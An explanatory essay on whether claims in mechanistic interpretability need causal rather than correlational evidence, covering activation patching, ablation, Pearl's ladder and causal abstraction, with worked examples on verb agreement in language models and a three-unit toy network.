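# Correlational and Causal Evidence in Mechanistic Interpretability

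## Components, correlation and intervention: the terms of the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field typically claim that some part of the network is responsible for a particular behaviour. Correlational evidence for such a claim comes from running the network normally and recording which internal values vary with which inputs or outputs. Causal evidence comes from changing an internal value and observing the effect on the output. Researchers disagree about how much causal evidence a claim needs and whether correlational evidence can ever be enough.

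Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a language model (a network trained to predict the next word of a text) continues with "are", which agrees with the plural "keys" rather than the nearer singular noun "cabinet". Suppose a researcher runs the model on a thousand such beginnings, records one number from the middle of the network each time, and finds it high after plural subjects and low after singular ones. This correlation does not show that the number affects the model's choice of verb. The researcher would see the same pattern if the number only helped the model choose between "it" and "they" later in the text, or if it had no effect on anything.

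### The parts of a network

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies verb agreement in Pythia-70m, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. A table inside the model assigns each token a vector, which in Pythia-70m is a list of 512 numbers. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five vectors, which stay in separate columns throughout the model.

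The columns pass through a series of layers, six of them in Pythia-70m. For every token, each layer computes one vector from its attention heads and another from its neurons, and adds both to the vector already in the column. Information therefore accumulates from layer to layer.

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple curve. One common curve turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a whole layer of neurons at once,

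a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b),

where a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the vector coming in, W holds the weights, b the constants, σ is the curve and a⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector going out. The value that a neuron takes on a given input is its activation. Training fixes the weights once and for all, whereas the activations differ from input to input.

Neurons work on one column at a time, and only attention heads carry information between columns. The model needs them to choose the right verb form because it predicts the next word from the last column, that of "cabinet", while the plural noun is in the second. A head computes three short vectors from each column, called the query, the key and the value. (This key is unrelated to the word "keys" in the sentence.) The head multiplies the query of the last token with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and writes the sum of the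 values, weighted by those shares, into the last column. If the token "keys" receives a large share, any information about grammatical number in its value vector reaches the column from which the model predicts the verb. After the last layer, the model compares the final column with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

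A property such as plurality need not sit in any one neuron. It may lie along a direction in activation space. If one pictures a vector of 512 numbers as a point in a space of 512 dimensions, a direction is a line through that space, and the position of an input along the line is a weighted sum of the activations:

d = α·a₁ + β·a₂ + …

The coefficients α, β and so on are not part of the network, so a researcher has to find them, usually by training a second, smaller model. Work on verbs gives good reason to take directions seriously. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that BERT, a language model from 2018, conjugates verbs using a linear encoding of the subject's number, and that manipulating this encoding predictably changes the accuracy of the verbs. The encoding starts in the subject's column and moves to the verb's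 column by the final layer. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the finding to six later models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million learned parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In these models, shifting the activations along a single axis inverts the choice between "is" and "are".

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can name and change, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction or the output of a whole layer.

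### A complete causal graph

Each activation in a network is computed by a known formula from only the activations before it. A network is therefore what causal theorists call a structural causal model, a diagram of variables in which each variable has an equation giving its value from its immediate causes. Bleher points out in *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) that simple layered networks fit this definition directly. The input comes from outside, the activations are the inner variables, and the weights, constants and curves supply the equations. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls networks in general complete causal graphs because they fully account for how any valid input turns into an output.

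Few sciences are as well placed to test causal claims as mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who has a model's weights can run the same sentence through it as often as needed and set any activation to any value during a run. An epidemiologist who suspects that smoking causes a disease cannot rerun a patient's life, and so has to infer the causal diagram from incomplete data.

Yet the complete graph does not answer the question about the verb, because it has millions of arrows and almost every activation has some path to the output. Bleher observes that testing only whether changing a neuron changes anything after it merely recovers the wiring diagram. Researchers want a much smaller graph that still accounts for "are" and whose few nodes a person can understand. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of those nodes as the central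 decision of an interpretability study. A mediator is a component through which the input affects the output. A whole layer is easy to test as a mediator, but it contains so much information that a positive result explains little. Single neurons are more specific, though many respond to several unrelated things. Directions often match one human concept better than neurons do, but there are infinitely many, so nobody can test them all.

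### Pearl's three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs (association, intervention and counterfactual) because evidence that answers a question on one rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

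To test for association, one asks whether the activation goes with plural verbs, or in symbols, whether p(plural verb | activation) differs from p(plural verb). Recordings of the network running normally are enough to answer this. Solinsky and Pakhomov began their search in Pythia-70m with such recordings. Their components were features, meaning directions that each stand for one property. They obtained these from a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they compared its values on singular and plural prompts using Cliff's delta, a statistic that is 1 if every plural value exceeds every singular value, −1 if every plural value is below every singular value, and somewhere between if the two sets overlap.

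The interventional question is whether changing the activation changes the verb, on average over many sentences. The quantity is p(plural verb | do(activation = v)), where Pearl's "do" means that somebody has set the activation to v, regardless of what the input would have produced. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed plural features from the columns of plural subject nouns, the model produced singular verbs, and adding the features to singular nouns made it produce plural verbs. They also found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m affect the verb, so a feature can correlate perfectly with plural subjects and still fail the interventional test.

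The reverse also happened. Setting one feature in the fifth layer to a high value at the end of a prompt strongly promoted plural verbs. But when the model ran normally on sentences like "The man that the dogs see", that feature followed the number of the nearer noun, "dogs", although the next verb has to agree with "man". Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that the model does not use the feature for agreement in this construction, even though a researcher can change the verb by setting it. They found this by going back to the recordings, so observation is still needed even when researchers can intervene.

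The counterfactual question is whether this sentence would have continued with "is" if the activation had been different. It concerns one run that has already taken place, so an average over many sentences cannot answer it. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of "are" from 0.90 to 0.60 on average over a hundred sentences. The probability may have dropped by 0.30 in every sentence, or it may have stayed at 0.90 in sixty of them and fallen to 0.15 in the other forty. In the second case, the answer for "The keys to the cabinet" depends on which group it belongs to.

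Pearl's procedure for counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction infers the outside circumstances from what happened, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction uses the equations to compute the result, with those circumstances held fixed. Abduction is the hard part when the subject is a patient, because many of the circumstances went unrecorded, but a network run on a known sentence seems to leave little to infer. It is therefore open to dispute whether the standard experiment of overwriting an activation already answers the counterfactual question, although Joshi and colleagues place it on the rung of intervention.

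### Causal dependence and the indirect effect

Most causal work on networks relies, usually without discussion, on a definition by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis (1973) says that an event E causally depends on an event C if and only if E would have occurred if C had occurred, and would not have occurred if C had not. David Hume had included the second condition in a definition of cause in 1748. In Lewis's sense, the activation produces the verb if the model continues with "are" when the activation has the value typical of plural subjects, and would have continued with something else if the activation had not had that value.

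According to Mueller, Lewis held that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, and in 1986 he extended his account to chains of cause and effect of any length. The extended account suits neural networks, where the plural noun may affect an early activation, which affects a head, which affects the last column.

A definition in terms of events that happen or fail to happen is too coarse for a model that gives "are" a probability of 0.70. Later theorists therefore put quantities in place of events, and the one that interpretability researchers use most is the indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues write it as

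IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, z is the mediator, z₁ is the value z takes on x without intervention, z₂ is the value the researcher gives it instead, and m is some measure of the output. Because the input is the same in both terms, any difference between them must come from the change in z.

As an example with invented numbers, let x be "The keys to the cabinet" and let m be the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". In the normal run, the model gives "are" 0.70 and "is" 0.10, so m is 0.60. The researcher then sets one activation to the value it takes on "The key to the cabinet", and the model gives "are" 0.30 and "is" 0.45, so m is −0.15. The indirect effect is 0.60 − (−0.15) = 0.75.

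The size of the 0.75 effect is best judged against the total effect, which is the change in m when one swaps the whole sentence for its singular counterpart without intervening inside the network. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.05 and "is" a probability of 0.75 after "The key to the cabinet", m is −0.70 and the total effect is 1.30. The single activation would then account for about 58 per cent of the total effect.

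Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of m. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured the output by a ratio, the probability of the originally wrong verb form divided by that of the originally right one, and took the relative change in that ratio as the effect. On the invented numbers the ratio starts at 0.10/0.70, or one seventh. Changing the activation raises it to 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, which is a relative change of 9.5. Swapping the sentence raises it to 15, a relative change of 104. The same activation in the same experiment now accounts for 9 per cent of the total effect. Neither figure is wrong, but a claim that a component carries "most" of an effect means little until one knows the scale. (In GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, Finlayson and colleagues found total effects between 1,000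 and 5,000 on their scale for sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject.)

### Activation patching

Researchers usually measure an indirect effect with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another.

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and call for different answers, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". They should have the same number of tokens, so that the columns line up.
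2. Run the model on the singular sentence and store the activation of the component under study, for instance the output of one attention head in the last column.
3. Run the model on the plural sentence without any change and note the probabilities of "are" and "is".
4. Run the plural sentence again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, replace its output with the stored one, and let every later layer compute as usual from there.
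5. Compare the probabilities of the two plural runs.

Everything before the head is the same in both plural runs, so any difference in the verb comes from the replacement. Researchers repeat this for every head or neuron of interest and average over many pairs of sentences to map where number information affects the verb. They can also put the plural activation into the singular sentence to see how far it restores "are".

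Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched in this restoring direction across 29 languages and five families of open models. Their prompts named a verb, asked for its present tense and ended in a pronoun. They called the prompt with the desired form clean and the one with the contrasting pronoun corrupted, and for each head they put the clean output into the corrupted run. With Δ for the logit of the right form minus the logit of the competing form, they scored each head by

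recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted),

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head that changes nothing scores 0, and one that restores the clean preference completely scores 1. If Δ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or one half.

The high-scoring heads overlapped considerably among languages that conjugate their verbs, but much less between those languages and ones that do not, such as Chinese. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the maps describe only successful agreement. Five years earlier, Finlayson and colleagues tried the same kind of analysis on GPT-2's attention heads and found no consistent pattern, although patching single neurons worked.

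### Other replacement values

The stored activation from a contrasting sentence is only one possible z₂. Because the two sentences differ only in grammatical number, this choice isolates components that respond to number, but it misses components that matter equally in both sentences, such as one that detects that a verb is due.

Ablation removes all of a component's information. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but Mueller and colleagues object that zero has no special meaning for most components. A neuron's activation may normally be near a quite different value, so setting it to zero disturbs the network in a way no input sentence would. Bleher similarly argues that zeroing a neuron directly puts the network into a combined state that no input could produce. Sparse autoencoder features are an exception because they are inactive most of the time, which makes zero their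 usual value.

Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a sample of text. Resampling replaces it with the activation from a random, unrelated input. Causal tracing adds random noise. These methods test whether the component contains anything the behaviour needs, but don't identify what that is. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may well make "is" less probable relative to "are" after a sentence about a dog. The effect would be real, but it would reveal almost nothing about how the model handles agreement. A large effect can therefore be a poor guide to a component's role, and patching also misses some components that contribute.

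### Three uses of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has different meanings in this literature, and a single experiment on verb agreement can involve all of them. Finlayson and colleagues use "counterfactual input" to mean the contrasting sentence, such as "The key to the cabinet" when the original input was "The keys to the cabinet". Comparing the model's outputs on the two sentences gives the total effect. This comparison does not show that any particular component is responsible, because the experiment changes only the input and does not intervene inside the network.

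Mueller calls an activation counterfactual if the component would not have taken that value on the given input without intervention. This includes zeros and means as well as values stored from another sentence. Mueller considers it too narrow to reserve the word for contrasting inputs, because forcing a neuron to some other value can also reveal what it contributes. Counterfactual evidence in this broad sense is evidence of what the output would have been if a component had taken another value.

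Joshi and colleagues reserve the word "counterfactual" for Pearl's question about what would have happened in a single run that has already taken place. Bleher also starts from Pearl but adds the requirement that the network be able to reach the altered state. Bleher therefore looks for an altered input that suppresses the chosen neurons when the unchanged network processes it, rather than editing the activations directly.

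A study might set an attention head to its mean activation and report that the probability of "are" falls by 0.3 on average over 300 sentences. Mueller would call this counterfactual evidence, while Joshi and colleagues would call it interventional, since the average does not establish what would have happened for "The keys to the cabinet" in particular. A reader who knows "counterfactual" only as a term for contrasting inputs would expect each sentence to be paired with a contrasting one, which this study does not do.

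## The argument that understanding an algorithm means having a causal explanation

The aim of mechanistic interpretability gives one reason to doubt that correlational evidence can ever be enough. Mueller and colleagues describe the field's main challenge as recovering the algorithm behind a network's behaviour, and they take an algorithm to be "essentially equivalent to a complete causal graph explaining how a model will generalize".

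1. Mechanistic interpretability seeks the algorithm by which a network produces a behaviour.
2. Such an algorithm is essentially a complete causal graph, from which one can predict how the network will behave on new inputs.
3. A causal graph describes what would happen to some variables if others changed.
4. Networks with different causal graphs can produce the same patterns of co-occurrence in normal running.
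5. Patterns of co-occurrence therefore do not by themselves reveal the algorithm.

Mueller and colleagues state the first two premises and leave the other two implicit, since both are standard in the theory of causation. Their example is a model that refuses a user's request. It may be responding to toxicity, or merely to the mention of a demographic group that often comes up in toxic messages. The two may always occur together in the requests that researchers have tried. But a model that responds to toxicity would answer a polite question about the group, while a model that responds to the mention of the group would refuse it.

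Most of the weight rests on premise 2, which identifies an algorithm with a causal graph. A task from psychology shows how much depends on it. In the hierarchical equality task, a child sees two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe two circuits that solve it. Write each object as 1 or 0, and let same(x, y) be 1 if x equals y and 0 otherwise. One circuit works in stages:

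B₁ = same(A₁, A₂), B₂ = same(A₃, A₄), C = same(B₁, B₂),

where A₁ to A₄ are the objects and C is the answer. The other circuit also contains a variable D₁ = same(A₁, A₂), but it gets the answer in a single step, as a function D₂ of all four objects, and copies D₂ to C.

Both circuits give the correct answer on all sixteen possible inputs, and D₁ always has the same value as B₁. A researcher who recorded only that value and the answer could not tell which circuit produced the data, but intervening on the variable would distinguish them. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, both circuits output 0. Forcing B₁ from 1 to 0 changes the staged circuit's answer to 1, because same(0, 0) is 1, while forcing D₁ to 0 leaves the other circuit's answer at 0, because D₁ feeds into nothing.

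The argument works only if an algorithm includes the intermediate steps and how each depends on the others. If "algorithm" meant only the function from inputs to outputs, the two circuits would have the same algorithm, and anyone could find it by testing inputs.

The argument specifies what an explanation must contain, but not how a researcher must arrive at it. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues published backpropagation, the procedure that made it practical to train networks with several layers, and analysed the resulting networks by inspecting each activation and weight. Mueller and colleagues call this arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability and credit it with recovering the network's algorithm. Interest in interventions came only later. Rumelhart's group did not need them because the networks were small and the weights already specify how each value depends on the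 ones before it. Large language models are too big to read whole in this way, though researchers still work out parts of some algorithms from the weights. The argument therefore counts against explanations that rest on recorded activations alone, but not against every explanation reached without an experiment.

### Explanation as knowing what would have been different

The philosophical support for premise 2 comes mainly from James Woodward's account of causal explanation (2003), which Geiger and colleagues adopt. On this account, explaining why something happened means identifying the factors that made a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A good explanation also shows how one could, in principle, control the outcome. Someone who explains why a model wrote "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by citing an activation in the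 fifth layer should be able to say what the model would have written if that activation had been lower, which can't be determined from a table of the activation's values on a thousand sentences.

The mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, put more emphasis on parts. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Joshi and colleagues cite the paper for the original sense of "mechanistic" explanation, an account of how causes produce effects. The mechanists' standard is harder to meet than Woodward's. A researcher who finds that replacing a whole layer's output changes "are" to "is" has answered a what-if question, but still does not know which parts of the layer carry grammatical number or how they work together.

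Geiger and colleagues extend Woodward's account to computation. They argue that people already think of computational models in causal terms: a programmer who debugs a program asks which variable affected which, and Alan Turing's analysis of computability in 1936 was convincing partly because it gave a mechanical picture of one state bringing about the next. From this they derive a principle, "no computation without abstraction". A system implements an algorithm only if one can redescribe the system's variables and ignore some of their detail so that interventions on the system have the effects that the algorithm predicts. (Causal abstraction is the formal theory of when this holds.)

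The principle alone excludes very little. It counts the single-step circuit as an implementation of the staged one if one defines B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as same(D₁, D₂), although forcing this B₁ to a value requires replacing the function D₂ with a different one. Geiger and colleagues report a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that generalises the problem. If any redescription is allowed, every network that meets some minimal conditions, such as performing the task and being large enough, implements every algorithm for that task.

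Geiger and colleagues respond by asking what the explanation predicts about new cases. Suppose a child who solves the task with shapes and faces also knows "up" from "down". If the child uses the staged algorithm, the same steps should work at once for a pair of arrows. If the child fails with arrows, psychologists would conclude that they had the wrong algorithm, however well it fitted the earlier answers. There is some evidence that causal variables inside language models help with such predictions. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) located such variables and used them to predict how models behave on altered versions of a task, such as when the currency changes in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers. Mueller and colleagues' definition therefore needs its reference to generalisation, because without it far too many causal graphs would qualify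 as the algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make causation part of their definition of the field. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, rather than the surrounding software that picks words from its probabilities or lets it use tools. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, rather than convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and a falsifiable explanation could be shown to be wrong.

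Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal explanation with statistical explanation, which requires only association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. By that standard, both temperature and the number of shark attacks explain ice cream sales, even though the attacks don't cause the sales.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of an explanation's success is less strict than their definition. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it gives match the network's activations over a set of inputs. A mistaken account of the single-step circuit, on which D₂ is computed from D₁ and the last two objects, gives the right value for every variable on all sixteen inputs. It therefore scores perfectly, even though it wrongly implies that forcing D₁ to another value would change the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an explanation's causal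 structure must be faithful, and the example shows that matching activations cannot guarantee this.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Some of the disagreement about whether mechanistic work must be causal is verbal. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- in a narrow technical sense, for research that explains networks through their causal mechanisms;
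- in a broad technical sense, for any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights;
- in a narrow cultural sense, for research from a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through AI safety;
- in a broad cultural sense, for all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels most important to an image classifier's output and which many researchers had begun to distrust. The first explicit definition, from 2021, compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. That definition gave a goal but no method. Many researchers came to apply the term to any inspection of a model's internals, and its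 meaning remains loose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

A researcher who catalogues which features are active on plural nouns is doing mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense, but is not looking for an algorithm. Premise 1 is false of this work, so the argument does not apply to it. Mueller and colleagues accept this when they describe sparse autoencoders as correlational and say that mechanistic and causal interpretability only partly overlap.

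But stronger claims, such as "this head makes the model choose 'are'", need the same evidence whether or not the study is called mechanistic. Joshi and colleagues point out that anyone who says that a head mediates a behaviour, or that a feature controls a capability, has made a claim about causal influence inside the model.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe an even narrower technical sense, which they trace to Mueller, Geiger and their respective colleagues, that requires a complete causal path from input to output. For example, given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier "A" and attend to what came after it. Under the stricter definition, this explains only one stage. A researcher would also have to show how the model recognises that the text repeats a two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to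 the earlier "B" to predicting another. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this standard excludes most early work in the field and that few researchers have adopted it. The word "complete" in premise 2 is best read as an ideal. A partial causal graph can still be correct about the stage it covers, but the evidence for it would still have to show what happens when something is changed.

### Explanations that cite no causes

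Some philosophers reject premise 2, denying that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Geiger and colleagues cite Piccinini (2015) and Rusanen and Lappi (2016) as examples. Rusanen and Lappi hold that computational explanations are genuine explanations but describe formal dependencies rather than causal ones.

In the equality task, changing exactly one of the four objects always reverses the correct answer. This is because the answer is yes exactly when the number of 1s is even, and changing one object switches that number between even and odd. This mathematical explanation accounts for a regularity in the behaviour of both circuits without mentioning any inner variable, and no experiment on the circuits would improve it.

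Geiger and colleagues could reply by appealing to their distinction between a computation and the function it computes. In their view, the mathematical theory of recursive functions specifies which functions a machine can compute but does not model any computation. The fact about even numbers similarly describes only the function. It is true of both circuits, so it cannot help anyone decide which one a network contains.

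Ayonrinde and Jaburi also place two other kinds of non-causal explanation outside mechanistic interpretability, though they do not consider work outside it useless. One kind appeals to purpose, as when people say that the heart exists to pump blood. The other appeals to general laws, as when linguists explain the structure of human languages by a universal grammar. A researcher can therefore explain, without making any causal claim, why a certain way of handling verb agreement would give the right answers. But the claim that Pythia-70m handles agreement in that way is about the model's inner steps, and no formal result establishes it.

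### Judging by results

One can also accept that algorithms are causal but question whether researchers should look for them. Nanda and colleagues (2025) proposed a "pragmatic" programme for interpretability. In Joshi and colleagues' summary, researchers should start with an ultimate goal, choose a proxy task where success would bring them closer to that goal, and judge methods by their results on the task.

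Suppose the goal is to detect deception by models in public use. A proxy task might be to detect lies by a model that researchers have trained to lie. If a simple classifier on the model's activations detects these lies better than a detailed causal analysis, researchers following the pragmatic programme would choose the classifier, even if nobody understands why it works. The programme responds to a problem with how researchers had often judged sparse autoencoders. They measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct activations, or how well text descriptions of features predict when the features are active, but good scores on these measures are weak evidence about what a model has learned.

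The programme has an older philosophical background, which supports it less than one might expect. Pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey judged ideas by their practical consequences. Joshi and colleagues explain that, on this view, two theories are equivalent in practice if they lead to the same predictions and interventions. The two circuits for the equality task differ by this test, because forcing B₁ changes an answer and forcing D₁ does not.

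Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class with every claim. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. For verb agreement, it might be the average change in the probability of "are" when the output of one attention head is replaced. The intervention class is the range of changes under consideration, such as replacing the head's output only with outputs from singular sentences. The equivalence class contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. If two different circuits would respond identically to every replacement in the study, both belong to this class.

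They illustrate the point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A person who can only look at the filings, weigh them and pick them up will find no difference and has to treat them as the same. Bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference. Likewise, what a researcher can learn about a network depends on what they can do to it.

Joshi and colleagues are less committed to realism than Ayonrinde and Jaburi, although both groups treat causation as central. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to refer to things that really exist in the network. For Joshi and colleagues, identifiability concerns which structure the evidence can recover, and they leave open whether there is one true set of hidden variables behind it.

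Their reply to the pragmatic programme follows from this position. Success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to the goal, and showing that it does requires evidence that rules out other accounts of the model's internals on which the method would pass the proxy test but fail in use. For example, the lie detector might respond to something found only in models trained to lie, such as an unusual style of answering. Joshi and colleagues cite several failures of this general kind, including edits to a model's stored facts that revert when somebody paraphrases the question, and classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that fail when the inputs change.

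These failures show that pragmatists need evidence of transfer, but that evidence could come from testing the lie detector on many kinds of models and conversations as well as from a causal account of the model's internals. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive testing partly addresses the problem. They claim that their approach can also show which changes in the inputs are likely to cause failures, but acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it by making such predictions in advance. Whether causal explanations are worth the effort in practice is therefore an empirical question, and results like those of Huang and colleagues are evidence that they are.

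### Whether patching answers counterfactual questions

People who agree that explanations must be about what would have been different still disagree about whether activation patching supplies that knowledge. Joshi and colleagues say that it supplies only interventional knowledge, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. In their example, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris". The counterfactual question is whether it would have continued with "Rome" if the activation in the fifth layer had taken the value it has on "The Colosseum is in". They maintain that patching carries out only the action step of Pearl's procedure and lacks the structural model that the other two steps, abduction and prediction, require.

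Against this, one can argue that the network already is the structural model. Sander Beckers states the relevant rule for deterministic systems in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025):

P(V with X set to x | U = u, V = v) = P(V | do(X = x), U = u).

Here U stands for the background factors, V for the variables inside the system, and X for the ones that someone changes. The left side is the counterfactual probability given everything that actually happened, and the right side is the probability under an intervention with the same background factors. Once U is known, what actually happened adds no information, and in a deterministic system both sides are always 0 or 1.

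For a network with fixed weights, U is just the prompt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that networks are deterministic functions and that experiments on them are perfectly reproducible. Joshi and colleagues ask what, beyond the recorded activations, led this run to "Paris". The prompt and the weights alone determine the network's probabilities, so a researcher who reruns the Eiffel Tower prompt with the fifth-layer activation replaced learns exactly which probabilities the model would have given in that run.

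The word on the screen raises a complication, because the software usually draws it at random according to the probabilities. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the model gives "are" a probability of 0.70 and patching lowers this to 0.30. Suppose also that the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "are" if the number is below the probability of "are". In the actual run, it wrote "are".

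If the software stored the random number and it was 0.5, the patched run would not have produced "are". If the number wasn't kept, we know only that it was below 0.70, so the chance that it was also below 0.30, and that the patched run would have produced "are", is 0.30/0.70, or about 43 per cent. The interventional probability is 30 per cent, because it ignores what happened in the actual run. Pearl's first step therefore matters here, and a rerun answers the counterfactual question only if both the prompt and the random number are held fixed. If the draw were pure chance, with no underlying number determining the result, the answer on Beckers's account would again be 30 per cent, because he treats the outcomes under different interventions as independent.

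Joshi and colleagues also make a stronger point about concepts. A patch holds fixed the weights, the prompt and every activation that does not depend on the replaced one. That is enough to answer a question about the activation itself, but not to determine what the model would have written had it represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. The activation from the Colosseum prompt may carry information about an ancient amphitheatre as well as about a city, and the patch brings in all of it. To answer the question about location, one would have to change the location while holding the rest of the model's information about the building fixed. This requires an account of which parts of the activation represent what, which is what Joshi and colleagues mean by a model of the latent variables.

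The two positions are compatible once we specify which variables the counterfactuals are about. An exact rerun of a network gives counterfactual knowledge about its activations, but counterfactual knowledge about concepts depends on further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning. They also note that a counterfactual about a single run, however certain, does not justify any conclusion about other prompts. Researchers who want an algorithm that predicts behaviour on new inputs may therefore learn more from interventions on many varied prompts than from knowing exactly how one run would have changed.

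## Why a correlated component may have no effect

Some features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m had no effect on the verb. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this can happen.

### A network of three units

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. To stay with verb agreement, let x₁ be 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural, and let x₂ be 1 when the noun nearest the verb is plural. Suppose that half of all sentences have a plural subject and that the two inputs agree in 95 per cent of sentences, mostly because the nearest noun is the subject. "The keys to the cabinet" belongs to the remaining 5 per cent, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Three hidden units copy the inputs, and the output y, which is 1 for "are" and 0 for "is", is the larger of two of them:

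h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, h₃ = x₁, y = max(h₁, h₃).

No connection runs from h₂ to y. A thousand typical sentences give these values:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 475 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 475 |

A researcher who recorded only h₂ and y would find that they match on 950 of the thousand sentences, so h₂ predicts the verb with 95 per cent accuracy. Both are 1 half the time, which gives each a variance of 0.25, and their correlation is

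(P(h₂ = 1 and y = 1) − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.25 = (0.475 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.90.

Yet changing h₂ never changes y, because y does not causally depend on it. In Pearl's notation, p(y = 1 | h₂ = 1) is 0.95, but p(y = 1 | do(h₂ = 1)) and p(y = 1 | do(h₂ = 0)) are both 0.5.

The unit h₁ feeds into y, but ablating one unit at a time, a common test, would miss it. When a sentence has a plural subject, h₁ and h₃ are both 1. Setting h₁ to 0 leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, because h₃ is still 1. Setting h₃ to 0 changes nothing either, for the same reason. The verb changes only if the researcher sets both to 0. Someone who ran the test on all three units would therefore conclude that none of them matters.

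After a singular subject, however, h₁ and h₃ are both 0, and setting h₁ to 1 makes the output max(1, 0) = 1, so the network writes "are". Because of cases like this, Mueller recommends that researchers both ablate a component when it is active and inject a high activation when it is inactive, and count it as a cause if either change affects the behaviour. By this standard h₁ and h₃ are causes and h₂ is not. Researchers need both tests. If the output were instead the smaller of h₁ and h₃, ablating either one would change the verb after a plural subject, but injecting a high activation into either one would do nothing after a singular subject. Redundancy like that in the original network is also common in trained models.

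### The input as a common cause

According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if two quantities vary together, then the first affects the second, the second affects the first, or something else affects both. It is often impossible to tell which from observation alone. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) gives a table of how often each combination of two yes-or-no variables occurs, and constructs several neural models that reproduce the table exactly, including one with cause and effect reversed.

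In a network, the output of a run cannot affect an activation that the network computed earlier, which rules out one of the three possibilities. But the input affects both the component and the output, so a common cause, which statisticians call a confounder, is always a possible explanation of a correlation between them. In the three-unit network, h₂ and y vary together because each sentence supplies both x₁ and x₂, which usually agree. Any component that responded to something that tends to accompany plural subjects, such as the word "these", would also predict the verb.

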